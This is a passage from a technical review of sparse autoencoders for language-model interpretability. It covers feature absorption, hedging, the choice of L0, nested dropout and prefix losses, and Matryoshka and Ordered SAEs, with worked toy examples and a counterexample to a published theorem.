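- Some latents in the middle layers fire over long stretches of text and seem to mark its current topic, which differs from one text to another. When the researchers steered the model with 11 such pairs, a language model judging the results by examples from the same text was unsure in only 2% to 5% of cases. With examples from other texts, it was unsure in 53% to 80%.

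They explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Dense latents may also span the right subspace along the wrong axes. The removal experiment can't rule this out because it deletes the whole subspace at once.

Some dense latents are clearly useful, but sparsity rules penalize them. A latent for sentence position counts toward the limit on active latents for most inputs. It would also score badly on a column penalty such as Hoyer density, however well it matched what the network computes.

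### Curved features

The argument also assumes that one direction is enough for each feature. A network could, for example, represent the months of the year as points around a circle, which takes two directions. Researchers call the curve or surface formed by such a feature's values a feature manifold.

Four latents, pointing both ways along the two axes of the plane, can reconstruct every point on the circle. If the radius is 1, the L1 norm of the code averages 1.27. With eight evenly spaced latents, each point is closer to the latents that reconstruct it, and the average can fall to 1.05. With 24, it can fall to 1.006. All three sets can reconstruct the circle exactly, so the L1 penalty alone favours the larger sets, in which each latent covers a shorter arc.

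In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on a circle and found that the SAEs do tile it in this way, although the total loss fell only slightly. They worry that tiling uses up latents that could have captured rarer features.

To analyse this, they treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. Feature i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it gets nᵢ latents. The best division minimises

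p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent captures it completely and a second adds nothing. The N latents then go to the N most common features. With a curved feature, further latents keep reducing the loss. Suppose that pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), so that a larger α means rare features are rarer, and that the loss on each feature falls as 1/n^β. At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing. It follows that nᵢ is proportional to 1/i^γ, where

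γ = (1 + α) / (1 + β)

If β is greater than α, the number of features that get at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, it grows only as N^(1/γ), because most of the new latents go to the common features. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, 1/γ is 0.7, and a dictionary 1,000 times larger finds only about 126 times as many features. A single curved feature can be enough to cause this. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, and an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

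However, this depends on the feature always having the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the length of the activations vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs gained almost nothing from having more than about two latents per dimension. This is probably because whether an activation passes a latent's threshold depends on its length as well as its angle. A threshold that selects a narrow arc at length 1 selects everything within at least 60° on either side at length 2.

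Features in real networks probably vary in strength, which Michaud and colleagues consider the best argument that tiling is harmless in practice. They also found few groups of nearly parallel atoms in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. But nobody knows α or β for a real network, so they leave the question open. If tiling turns out to be common, selecting latents in blocks is one possible remedy.

### Absorption

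Even when every feature is a sparse direction, the sparsest accurate code may use other directions. Suppose a network represents red and crimson along perpendicular directions r and c of length one. Everything crimson is also red, so a plain red thing has the activation r and a crimson thing has r + c. Two dictionaries can represent both:

| Atoms | Code for plain red | Code for crimson | L0 for crimson | L1 for crimson |
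|---|---|---|---|---|
| r and c | 1 on r | 1 on r, 1 on c | 2 | 2 |
| r and (r + c)/√2 | 1 on r | √2 on the merged atom | 1 | 1.41 |

Both codes reconstruct every input exactly, so a sparsity penalty favours the second. An encoder can easily produce the second code. If the red latent's encoder vector is r − c, its activation is 1 on plain red things and 0 on crimson ones. Someone looking at the inputs that activate this latent would see only red things, with no sign that it ignores crimson.

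*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) names this problem feature absorption and proves that an L1 penalty can lead to it gradually. As the crimson atom includes more of r, the red latent's activation on crimson things can fall to match. The reconstruction stays exact, and the penalty keeps decreasing until that activation reaches zero.

Feature splitting is milder than absorption. One SAE had a latent for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for those that begin with a lowercase l. Together they cover the general feature, and each is easy to describe. With absorption, the general latent seems to cover everything but has exceptions that are hard to predict.

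A broader feature's latent can weaken even when the narrower feature doesn't always imply the broader one. In a toy network where the narrower feature occurred alone 5% of the time, the broader feature's latent still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present.

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models by having them name the first letter of a word, a task with answers that are easy to check. They studied Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not fire on "short", while another latent fired on variants of "short". The second latent's atom was about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Setting the second latent to zero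 affected the model's spelling of "short" much more than doing the same to any other latent. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from its atom.

They turned this test into a rate in four steps:

1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to recognise each first letter.
2. Find the latent, or the few split latents, that best detect the same letter.
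3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
4. Count a case of absorption if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its atom points partly along the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the general latent still fires weakly. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, since by then the model has moved the first-letter information to another token.

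Every SAE in the study showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones and some TopK SAEs that the researchers had trained themselves. The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with lower L0 and in those with more latents.

### Dictionaries that are too narrow

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes latents to mix features. Suppose only one latent is available for red and crimson, 30% of inputs are plain red, 10% are crimson, and the rest are neither. A latent that points exactly along r reconstructs plain red inputs perfectly but misses c on crimson ones, for a mean squared error of 0.10. Tilting the latent 17° towards c lowers the error to its minimum of 0.07, because the tilt adds less error on plain red inputs than it removes on crimson ones.

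Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, analysed this case and named the effect. Hedging requires only a correlation between a feature that has a latent and one that doesn't. If the two features are negatively correlated, the latent includes a negative component of the missing one. In their toy networks, a strong L1 penalty could prevent hedging between weakly correlated features, but it did not help when the correlation was negative or when one feature implied the other.

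| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity rule | Reconstruction error |
| Features with a latent | Both | Only one |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other, at least usually | Any correlation |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

To detect hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old latents contain parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the new latents learn the features. The measure is how far the old atoms shift along the new ones, minus the shift along random directions. In one test with a single added latent, the new latent learned to detect stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most detected "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link stylesheets.

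On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was worst in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. No width avoids both hedging and absorption. Prefix losses reduce absorption but increase hedging because they make the first few latents reconstruct the input on their own.

### Setting L0 too low or too high

Even a dictionary with enough latents can go wrong if too few of them are allowed to fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a toy network with 50 features on perpendicular directions, random correlations between them, and an average of 11 active per input. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on it with three budgets:

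- With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features.
- With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of features correlated with its own.
- With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures.

An SAE built by hand from the true features and limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. When the L0 limit is too low, training therefore favors mixing features because doing so lowers the error. In a smaller toy network with a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started from the correct solution moved away from it when the limit was 1.8.

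This undermines the usual way to compare SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the method with less error. Below the true L0, a mixed dictionary would score better than a perfect one. Much of the evidence that JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK improve on earlier SAEs comes from such plots.

Since the true L0 of a language model is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used sparse probing as a guide. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and tested them on more than 100 classification tasks. For both models, probing scores peaked at an L0 of around 200. Because many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

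In the first-letter experiments, the best single latents came from SAEs with a lower L0, about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues caution against treating these values as optimal, because the results varied by letter. The two studies also used different SAEs and tests, but the gap is a reason to doubt that one L0 is best for every concept.

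Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reach a similar view by comparing SAE latents at L0s of 200 and 750. Some latents seemed cleaner at 750 and others more mixed, so a single L0 may be too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, lost much less probing accuracy at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs did.

They also propose a way to choose L0 without labelled data, using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. At the wrong L0, many latents contain parts of the same features, which makes their atoms more alike, so the average should be lowest near the right L0. This worked in the toy networks and gave a clear minimum for Llama, but for one layer of Gemma the average was almost flat over a wide range of L0. The measure is therefore better at ruling out an L0 that is much too low than at finding the best one. It also requires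 training an SAE at each candidate value.

Raising an L0 budget that is too low removes the reward for mixing correlated features, but the increase has to happen early in training. In the toy network with a true L0 of 11, an SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many incorrect latents.

Choosing a better L0 helps less with absorption. In the red and crimson example, both dictionaries have zero error, so with a large enough L0 budget the training objective no longer favours the merged code, but it doesn't penalise it either. Gemma Scope SAEs with higher L0 had less absorption, but none was free of it. Raising L0 also can't add the latents that a narrow dictionary lacks.

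### Are sparser latents easier to interpret?

Some evidence supports this last step of the argument. In Jacquier and colleagues' tests on image embeddings, halving a TopK budget made the images that activate a latent more similar to one another. But this measure is based only on the inputs on which a latent fires. Absorption could even improve the score, because a red latent that doesn't fire on crimson is active on a narrower range of images.

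In the first-letter experiments, the letter latents in SAEs with low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall. Most of the tokens they fired on began with the right letter, but they missed many others that did. In SAEs with high L0, the letter latents tended to have low precision and high recall. A sparser latent can therefore be easier to describe from its examples, but the description is a less reliable guide to when it fires.

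Sparsity may also favour simple cues over complex concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider a simplified network that represents reasoning in two parts. The first is a cue that often accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait", and lies along a single direction. The second varies with the wording and the reasoning steps, and is spread over many directions.

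Suppose the second part has a total size of about 1, spread over 100 perpendicular directions, so that it is typically about 0.1 along each. An L1 penalty of weight 0.5 sets anything below 0.25 to zero, which removes nearly all of the second part, while a cue of size 1 still gets an activation of 0.75. By their theorem, the code keeps on average at most 1.4% of the second part's squared size, even though the dictionary contains all the right directions. With only 25 directions, the upper bound would be 29%.

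They then tested latents that other researchers might take for reasoning features. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into text that contained no reasoning. This measurably raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination, although the effect was small for some.

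A language model searched for counterexamples for 248 of the latents that did not respond. It wrote text that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

The standard was strict, since a latent had to respond to reasoning however it was worded and ignore everything else. A network could also spread reasoning over many latents, none of which would pass alone. Ma and colleagues did not compare SAEs at different levels of sparsity, so their experiments show that these latents detect reasoning poorly, but not that sparsity is the cause.

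## What it means to order features by importance

None of the sparsity rules orders latents, so a reader who wants to start with the most important ones needs a definition of importance and a way to train for it.

### Four meanings of importance

Researchers use the word in at least four senses:

- Variance explained is the amount by which the reconstruction error rises if the latent is missing.
- Frequency is the share of inputs on which the latent fires.
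- Generality is the breadth of the concept. Punctuation, for example, is more general than commas.
- Effect on the output is how much the network's predictions change if the latent is removed.

These can disagree even in a very simple case. Suppose latents A and B have perpendicular atoms of length one and never fire together. A fires more often, B fires more strongly, and the later layers of the network amplify A's direction by a factor of three:

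| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs on which it fires | 10% | 2% |
| Activation when it fires | 1 | 5 |
| Contribution to the reconstruction | 0.10 × 1² = 0.1 | 0.02 × 5² = 0.5 |
| Amplification by later layers | 3 | 1 |
| Mean squared effect on the output | 3² × 0.1 = 0.9 | 1² × 0.5 = 0.5 |

Latent A is more important by frequency and by effect on the output, but latent B is more important by variance explained. A prefix loss, the reconstruction error when using only the first k latents, depends on variance explained. The one-latent prefix has an error of 0.1 with B first and 0.5 with A first. Training on prefix losses therefore puts B first, even though it is the rarer latent.

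Generality agrees with frequency when one concept implies the other. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so punctuation must be at least as common as commas. This rule doesn't hold for unrelated concepts, and a latent for the word "the" may fire far more often than one for animals. Generality can also conflict with variance. Suppose 40% of inputs contain a broad feature at strength 1, and a quarter of those also contain a narrower feature at strength 3 in a perpendicular direction. The broad feature contributes 0.4 × 1² = 0.4 to the mean squared norm of the reconstruction, and the narrower one contributes 0.1 × 3² = 0.9.

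Of the four measures, only effect on the output depends on the rest of the network. Ordering features by effect can give a different result from ordering them by frequency, since many of Sun and colleagues' dense (frequently active) latents lie partly in directions with little direct effect on the next token.

These meanings are easy to confuse. Matryoshka SAEs train on the prefix losses of several nested dictionary sizes, and Wang and colleagues say that they order features by abstraction. In the theory of their own method, Wang and colleagues number features by frequency, but the loss they minimise rewards variance explained.

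When atoms overlap, the variance a latent explains depends on which other latents are already in use. If two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the first alone can remove 64% of the squared length of an input that lies along the second, leaving only 36% for the second latent to remove. A prefix loss measures each latent by the error it removes once all the earlier latents are in use.

### Nested dropout

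Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, introduced a way to train an autoencoder so that its code can be cut short at any point. They wanted this for compression and search. With ordered codes 2,048 entries long, they could search a million items in about 200 microseconds, roughly 15,000 times faster than comparing every item.

Ordinary dropout switches off each unit of a network at random during training. Nested dropout draws a single cut-off b at random, keeps latents 1 to b, and sets all later ones to zero. Latent 5 is therefore never present without latents 1 to 4. If wᵦ is the probability of the cut-off b and Eᵦ is the prefix loss with b latents, the average loss is

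w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₘEₘ

To see why this produces an order, let sⱼ be the probability that the cut-off is j or later, so that latent j is kept. Each latent lowers the error by some amount, and the average loss counts that amount only when the latent is present. With E₀ as the error when no latents are used, the loss equals

E₀ − s₁(E₀ − E₁) − s₂(E₁ − E₂) − … − sₘ(Eₘ₋₁ − Eₘ)

The weights s₁, s₂, … decrease, so the loss is lowest when the early latents remove as much error as possible. The order is strict only if every cut-off has a positive probability. If no prefix ever ends at latent 3, for example, latents 3 and 4 are always present or absent together, and swapping them does not change the loss.

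### Why a linear autoencoder then finds principal components

Mixing the latents of an ordinary linear autoencoder leaves the full reconstruction unchanged but changes the reconstructions from prefixes. Suppose the data have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along a perpendicular one. Two latents along these axes reconstruct everything, as do two latents rotated by 45°. But the first latent alone leaves an error of 1 when it lies along the higher-variance axis and 2.5 after the rotation. If the one-latent and two-latent prefixes each have a weight of ½, the average loss is 0.5 before the rotation and 1.25 after it.

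For every b, the leading b principal components are the best possible b latents, so principal component analysis minimises every prefix loss at once. Since every weight is positive, any solution that minimises the weighted average of these losses must also minimise each of them. The contribution of latent b is therefore the difference between the best reconstruction with b latents and the best with b − 1, which is the b-th principal component.

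Rippel and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, up to the sign of each atom, if the atoms are also required to be perpendicular and of length one. When all the variances are different, the subtraction shows that the directions are already determined, so this requirement only fixes the scale.

In this linear case, ordering does not worsen the final reconstruction. *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* (Bekasov and Murray, 2020) tested nested dropout on normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that model how probable each data point is. The first data set had variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 along three perpendicular axes. In one version of a linear flow, nested dropout reduced the error of a one-dimensional reconstruction from 0.321 to 0.037, the same as for principal component analysis, without worsening the flow's fit to the data. With a nonlinear flow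 on images of clothing, reconstructions from only the first few dimensions were again much better, but the log-likelihood on test images became about 4% worse. In three of four other settings, the flow with ordering also had a slightly worse likelihood than the flow without it.

Outside the linear case, usually no single solution minimises every prefix loss. *PCAE* (2026) notes that the methods for recovering principal components exactly in linear autoencoders do not extend to nonlinear ones. Nested dropout can still order a nonlinear network's latents usefully, as it did for Rippel and colleagues' image codes, but it no longer guarantees which latents the network will learn.

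### Late latents and slow training

Rippel and colleagues drew the cut-off from a geometric distribution, in which each further latent is kept with a fixed probability. With 100 latents and a probability of 0.9, the cut-off falls beyond latent 50 only about 0.5% of the time, so the later latents hardly train.

Their remedy, unit sweeping, relies on the same imbalance. A latent's training depends little on latents much later in the order, because those are rarely present, so the first latent settles early. They then freeze it, train the rest until the second settles, freeze that one, and so on. Frozen latents still contribute to the reconstruction. Wang and colleagues used a simpler schedule in a toy experiment, freezing one more latent after a fixed number of passes through the data. *σ-PCA* (2023) points out that sweeping requires a lot of computation when there are many components.

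Sampling is only one reason training is slow. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, replaced the random cut-off with the exact average over all cut-offs. This removed the noise, but convergence was still slow. Training found the right subspace quickly but took much longer to rotate the latents into place, and more latents made this worse. By then the reconstruction error was already low, so it was of little use for detecting that the order was still wrong.

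The two-axis example shows why. If the variances are v₁ and v₂ and the perpendicular atoms are rotated from the axes by an angle θ, the one-latent error is v₂ + (v₁ − v₂) sin²θ. With variances of 1.01 and 1, even the worst rotation adds only 0.01 to the error. The training loss therefore barely favors one order over the other, although the latents would look completely different to someone comparing two runs. Bao and colleagues sped up convergence by adding a term to the update that rotates the latents directly.

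### Adding up every prefix loss

With a linear decoder, a much shorter calculation gives the same exact average as computing a separate reconstruction for each prefix. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, the separate method would take 16,384 reconstructions per input.

Subtract the decoder bias from the activation a, and let the prefix weights w₁, …, wₘ add up to 1. The prefix loss for b latents is

‖a − z₁d₁ − z₂d₂ − … − zᵦdᵦ‖²

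Expanding the square gives three kinds of terms: ‖a‖², a term −2zⱼ(dⱼ · a) for each latent in the prefix, and a term zᵢzⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ) for each pair of latents in the prefix, counting each latent's pair with itself. Now add the prefixes together. Latent j appears in prefix j and every longer one, whose total weight is sⱼ. A pair appears only in prefixes that contain both latents, so its weight Sᵢⱼ is the s of whichever comes later. The whole sum is

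‖a‖² − 2 Σⱼ sⱼzⱼ(dⱼ · a) + Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ)

For three latents and equal prefix weights of ⅓, all three prefixes contain latent 1, two contain latents 1 and 2 together, and only one contains latent 3. The matrix S is therefore the following table divided by 3:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Latent 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Latent 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary reconstruction error is the same formula with every entry of S and every sⱼ equal to 1, so imposing a strict order only multiplies the existing terms by fixed numbers. Latents with zero activation contribute nothing, so an input with 64 active latents needs a block of 64 × 64 pairs, however large the dictionary is.

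Dooms and Gauderis (2025) use this method in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* and note that it applies to any autoencoder with a linear decoder. They build S from a triangular matrix of ones and zeros, but their printed formula has the transpose on the wrong side. With their definition of the triangular matrix, the formula gives S the rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 3), which would put the most important latent last.

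Exact averages over prefixes predate this calculation. *Information-Ordered Bottlenecks for Adaptive Semantic Compression* (2023) describes Triangular Dropout, which computes every truncation at every training step. *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders* (Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proposed a loss for linear autoencoders that Bao and colleagues identify as the case with equal prefix weights.

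If the atoms are perpendicular, only the diagonal of S matters. A latent in position j whose activations have mean square v then lowers the average loss by sⱼv. With two latents and equal weights, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = ½. If A has mean square 0.1 and B has 0.5, putting B first lowers the loss by 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, while putting A first lowers it by 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. The best order runs from the largest mean square to the smallest.

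The choice of prefix weights determines how steeply importance falls. Equal weights make sⱼ fall linearly from 1 to 1/m, while a geometric distribution makes it fall exponentially. Even the linear decline may be too steep, since sⱼ for the last of 16,384 latents is 1/16,384 of its value for the first. Dooms and Gauderis suggest a gentler schedule but had not tried one.

Falling weights also make a sparsity penalty stronger relative to the reconstruction error for later latents. In the earlier calculation for one latent, an L1 penalty of weight λ reduced an activation by λ/2. If the reconstruction error is multiplied by sⱼ, the reduction grows to λ/(2sⱼ). With λ = 1 and three latents, an activation of 3 becomes 2.5 in the first position, 2.25 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Far down a large dictionary, the penalty would reduce almost any latent to zero. Dooms and Gauderis therefore recommend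 scaling sparsity penalties according to position in the order, and Rippel and colleagues made a similar adjustment by fixing the ratio between the gradients of the penalty and of the reconstruction error. TopK needs no such adjustment because it has no sparsity penalty.

### Does a strict order recover the true features?

Wang and colleagues combine a TopK budget with prefix losses at every length and call the result an Ordered SAE. All the prefixes use the same TopK code. They also state a theorem about which latents this method learns. It assumes that:

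- every input is an exact combination of at most k atoms from a true dictionary of m atoms, each of length one, with non-negative activations;
- the spark of the true dictionary, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, is greater than 2k;
- the SAE has m latents, its encoder can be any function, and every prefix has a positive weight;
- the true atoms are numbered from the most frequent to the least frequent.

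Wang and colleagues conclude that any SAE that minimizes the average loss has exactly the true atoms, in that order, and the true activations. They first prove that such an SAE must also minimize the error when all its latents are used, and here that minimum is zero. The spark condition then implies that the atoms are the true ones up to order and scale, and the frequency assumption fixes the order.

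Two atoms are enough to test the lemma. Suppose they have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and each input contains exactly one of them at strength 1, the first on 51% of inputs and the second on 49%. The SAE has two latents and a budget of k = 1, and it weights the two prefixes equally. This setup satisfies all of the assumptions.

One possible SAE leaves its second latent unused and points its first halfway between the two atoms. The squared cosine between this bisector and either atom is 0.9, so the error is 0.1 on every input. With the true dictionary, an input that contains the second atom can activate either the second latent, in which case the one-latent prefix reconstructs nothing, or the first latent at strength 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.36.

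| SAE | Error with one latent | Error with both | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisector, second latent unused | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| True atoms, each input on its own atom | 0.49 | 0 | 0.245 |
| True atoms, every input on the first atom | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Up to swapping the two atoms, only the second row reaches zero error with one active latent, and its average loss is more than twice the bisector's. An SAE that minimises the average loss therefore does not minimise the full reconstruction error, so the lemma and the theorem are false as stated. Making the dictionary overcomplete does not fix this. With a third, very rare atom in the same plane and equal weights on three prefixes, the true dictionary's loss is about 0.16 and the bisector's is still about 0.10.

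In the appendix proof, Wang and colleagues try to lower the error by slightly changing the last atom, which affects only the longest prefix. If the last latent never fires, changing its atom has no effect. They dismiss this case by claiming that removing the unused latent would lower the loss, but removing it leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The proof also has a gap when the last latent does fire. The direction of the change is given by the sum of the leftover errors, each multiplied by the latent's activation. They infer that this sum is nonzero because neither the errors nor the activations are all zero, but the terms can cancel.

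The lemma requires a dictionary that minimises every prefix loss at once. Rippel and colleagues' version of the argument works because principal components do this for a linear autoencoder, but sparse dictionaries generally do not. A different remedy is to put less weight on short prefixes. In the two-atom case, the true dictionary minimises the weighted loss if the first prefix has a weight below about 0.2.

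When all prefixes have equal weight, larger dictionaries make the problem worse. Suppose m atoms occur equally often at strength 1, one per input, and two of them have a cosine of κ. Merging these two into a bisector in first place adds an error of (1 − κ)/m to every prefix, but it also lets the other latents move forward one position, which lowers the average error by (m − 1)/m². Merging therefore lowers the loss whenever κ is greater than 1/m. With 100 latents, a cosine just above 0.01 is enough. Real features are not equally frequent, so the threshold will differ in practice, but the same incentive to merge features underlies hedging.

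The theorem's claim about order also fails, even without overlap between atoms. Latents A and B satisfy every assumption, and their atoms are perpendicular. The theorem would put A first because it is more frequent, for an average loss of 0.25, but putting B first gives 0.05. Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that the learned atoms are in order of frequency instead of deriving that order from the loss. Frequency order would follow for perpendicular atoms if every feature had the same mean squared strength when active. Their toy data have this property because all the strengths come from one distribution, so the experiment could not have revealed that the order with the lowest loss can differ from frequency order.

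The step between these two also needs more than the spark condition, which makes the code unique only for a fixed dictionary. In the red and crimson example, two dictionaries gave exact codes with at most two active latents. Ruling out the wrong one requires data with more varied combinations of features, such as something crimson that is not red.

The case for Ordered SAEs therefore has to come from experiments. In Wang and colleagues' toy data, Ordered SAEs recovered the true atoms better than the alternatives.

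### One order for all inputs, or a new one for each

A fixed order is different from ranking latents by activation on each input, as TopK does. *Rank Ordered Autoencoders* (Bertens, 2016) used such a per-input ranking in training. For each input, the method sorts the latents from highest to lowest activation, adds their contributions in that order, and penalises the remaining error after each step. It learned sparse codes for small image patches without a sparsity penalty or budget, although some rarely active latents did not train properly.

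Suppose three latents have perpendicular atoms, and their activations are (3, 0.8, 0) on one input and (0, 1, 4) on another. Ranking by activation puts latent 1 first on the first input and latent 3 first on the second. Keeping only the first-ranked latent then leaves squared errors of 0.64 and 1. A fixed order has to start with the same latent on both inputs. The best choice is latent 3, which leaves squared errors of 9.64 and 1. Bertens makes a related objection to nested dropout, arguing that a strict order limits how a code can represent an input.

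Ranking latents separately for each input does not make their indices meaningful. If we renumber the latents, sorting by activation still puts them in the same sequence, so the loss does not change. The permutation ambiguity of an ordinary SAE therefore remains, and two training runs are no easier to compare. A fixed order can remove that ambiguity, at least when the latents' contributions clearly differ.

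The two orders also suit different tasks. To explain a single input, a reader would start with the latents most strongly active on it, because the first 100 latents in a fixed order may all be inactive on that input. To survey a whole dictionary, the reader needs the fixed order, because the ranking by activation changes from input to input. An Ordered SAE uses both. It selects k latents for each input by activation, and the fixed order determines which prefixes include them.

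## Nested and ordered sparse autoencoders in practice

Training on every prefix of a large dictionary gives the last latents almost no weight in the loss. One compromise, the Matryoshka SAE, uses only a few prefix lengths, so its loss orders blocks of latents but not the latents within each block. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly to prevent absorption, in which a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific one has taken over its direction.

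### One training step

In their main experiments, Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 latents and five prefixes, which end at latents 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each training step takes a batch of 2,048 activation vectors and works as follows:

1. The encoder computes all 65,536 pre-activations for every input, and BatchTopK picks the active latents from the whole dictionary.
2. The reconstruction starts as the decoder bias alone.
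3. The decoder adds the contributions of the active latents among the first 2,048 and records the squared error. It then adds those of latents 2,049 to 6,144 and records the error again, and so on to the end of the dictionary.
4. The loss is the sum of the five errors, plus the usual auxiliary loss to revive dead latents.

All five reconstructions use the same code, so a short prefix has no separate limit on its number of active latents. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, an average input had 32 active latents, and 22 of them were among the first 2,304, or one-sixteenth of the dictionary.

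A latent in the first block contributes to all five reconstruction errors, while one in the last block contributes to only one, so the weight on reconstruction falls by a factor of five from the first block to the last. This decline is much gentler than under a strict order with equal prefix weights.

Another version randomly draws new prefix lengths, mostly short ones, for every batch. On Gemma 2 2B it did slightly worse than fixed lengths at sparse probing and at removing spurious correlations, so Bussmann and colleagues used fixed lengths for their main results.

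### Why an early latent resists absorption

The earlier red and crimson example, with activations r and r + c, shows what a short prefix changes. The SAE has two latents, with the red one first, and trains on the one-latent prefix and the full dictionary. The two dictionaries treat plain red things identically, so only crimson inputs matter:

| For a crimson input | Atoms r and c | Atoms r and (r + c)/√2, red latent silent |
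|---|---|---|
| Squared error with the first latent only | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error with both latents | 0 | 0 |
| L1 norm of the first latent only | 1 | 0 |
| L1 norm of both latents | 2 | 1.41 |

If we ignore shrinkage and put an L1 penalty of weight λ on each prefix, the first dictionary has a loss of 1 + 3λ and the second has a loss of 2 + 1.41λ. The first is better when λ is below about 0.63. In an ordinary SAE, which has no one-latent prefix, any positive penalty favours absorption.

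This protection works only if some prefix includes the general latent but not the specific one. If both latents are in the same block, every prefix includes both or neither, so the full incentive for absorption remains. A first block of 2,048 latents can contain many such pairs.

Bussmann and colleagues settled on five prefixes as a reasonable balance. Using ten, which makes the blocks shorter, reduced absorption slightly, as expected, but the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions much less well and automated interpretability scores dropped. With three, the reconstructions preserved predictions better, but absorption increased.

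### Results on toy data and language models

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic data set with 20 known features arranged in a tree, each with its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. A child feature can occur only when its parent does. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 latents each. In the ordinary SAE, a parent's latent switched off when one of its children was present. The parent's latent stayed on in the Matryoshka SAE, whose atoms matched the true directions with little overlap. Since the features do not outnumber the dimensions, the test provides little evidence about how well the method works under superposition.

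The next test used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for each of the two names and also one that fired on all female names. This is a single hand-picked example, but a fairly demanding one because the Matryoshka SAE's dictionary was much larger.

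The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 500 million tokens of text. Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other kinds, all trained on the same data in the same order. With an average of 40 active latents, the results against BatchTopK were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate in the first-letter task | 0.05 | 0.49 |
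| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 1 | 3 |

Matryoshka reconstructions explained two percentage points less variance, but at higher L0 the language model predicted text about as well from them as from the other reconstructions. The Matryoshka autoencoders took about 50% longer to train.

The first-letter task is the one that researchers used to define absorption, so a method built to prevent absorption ought to do well on it. Three other tests indicate that the benefit extends to other concepts:

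- In sparse probing with a single latent, which covered 35 tasks on professions, sentiment, language, code and news, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level and beat all the other SAEs at low L0.
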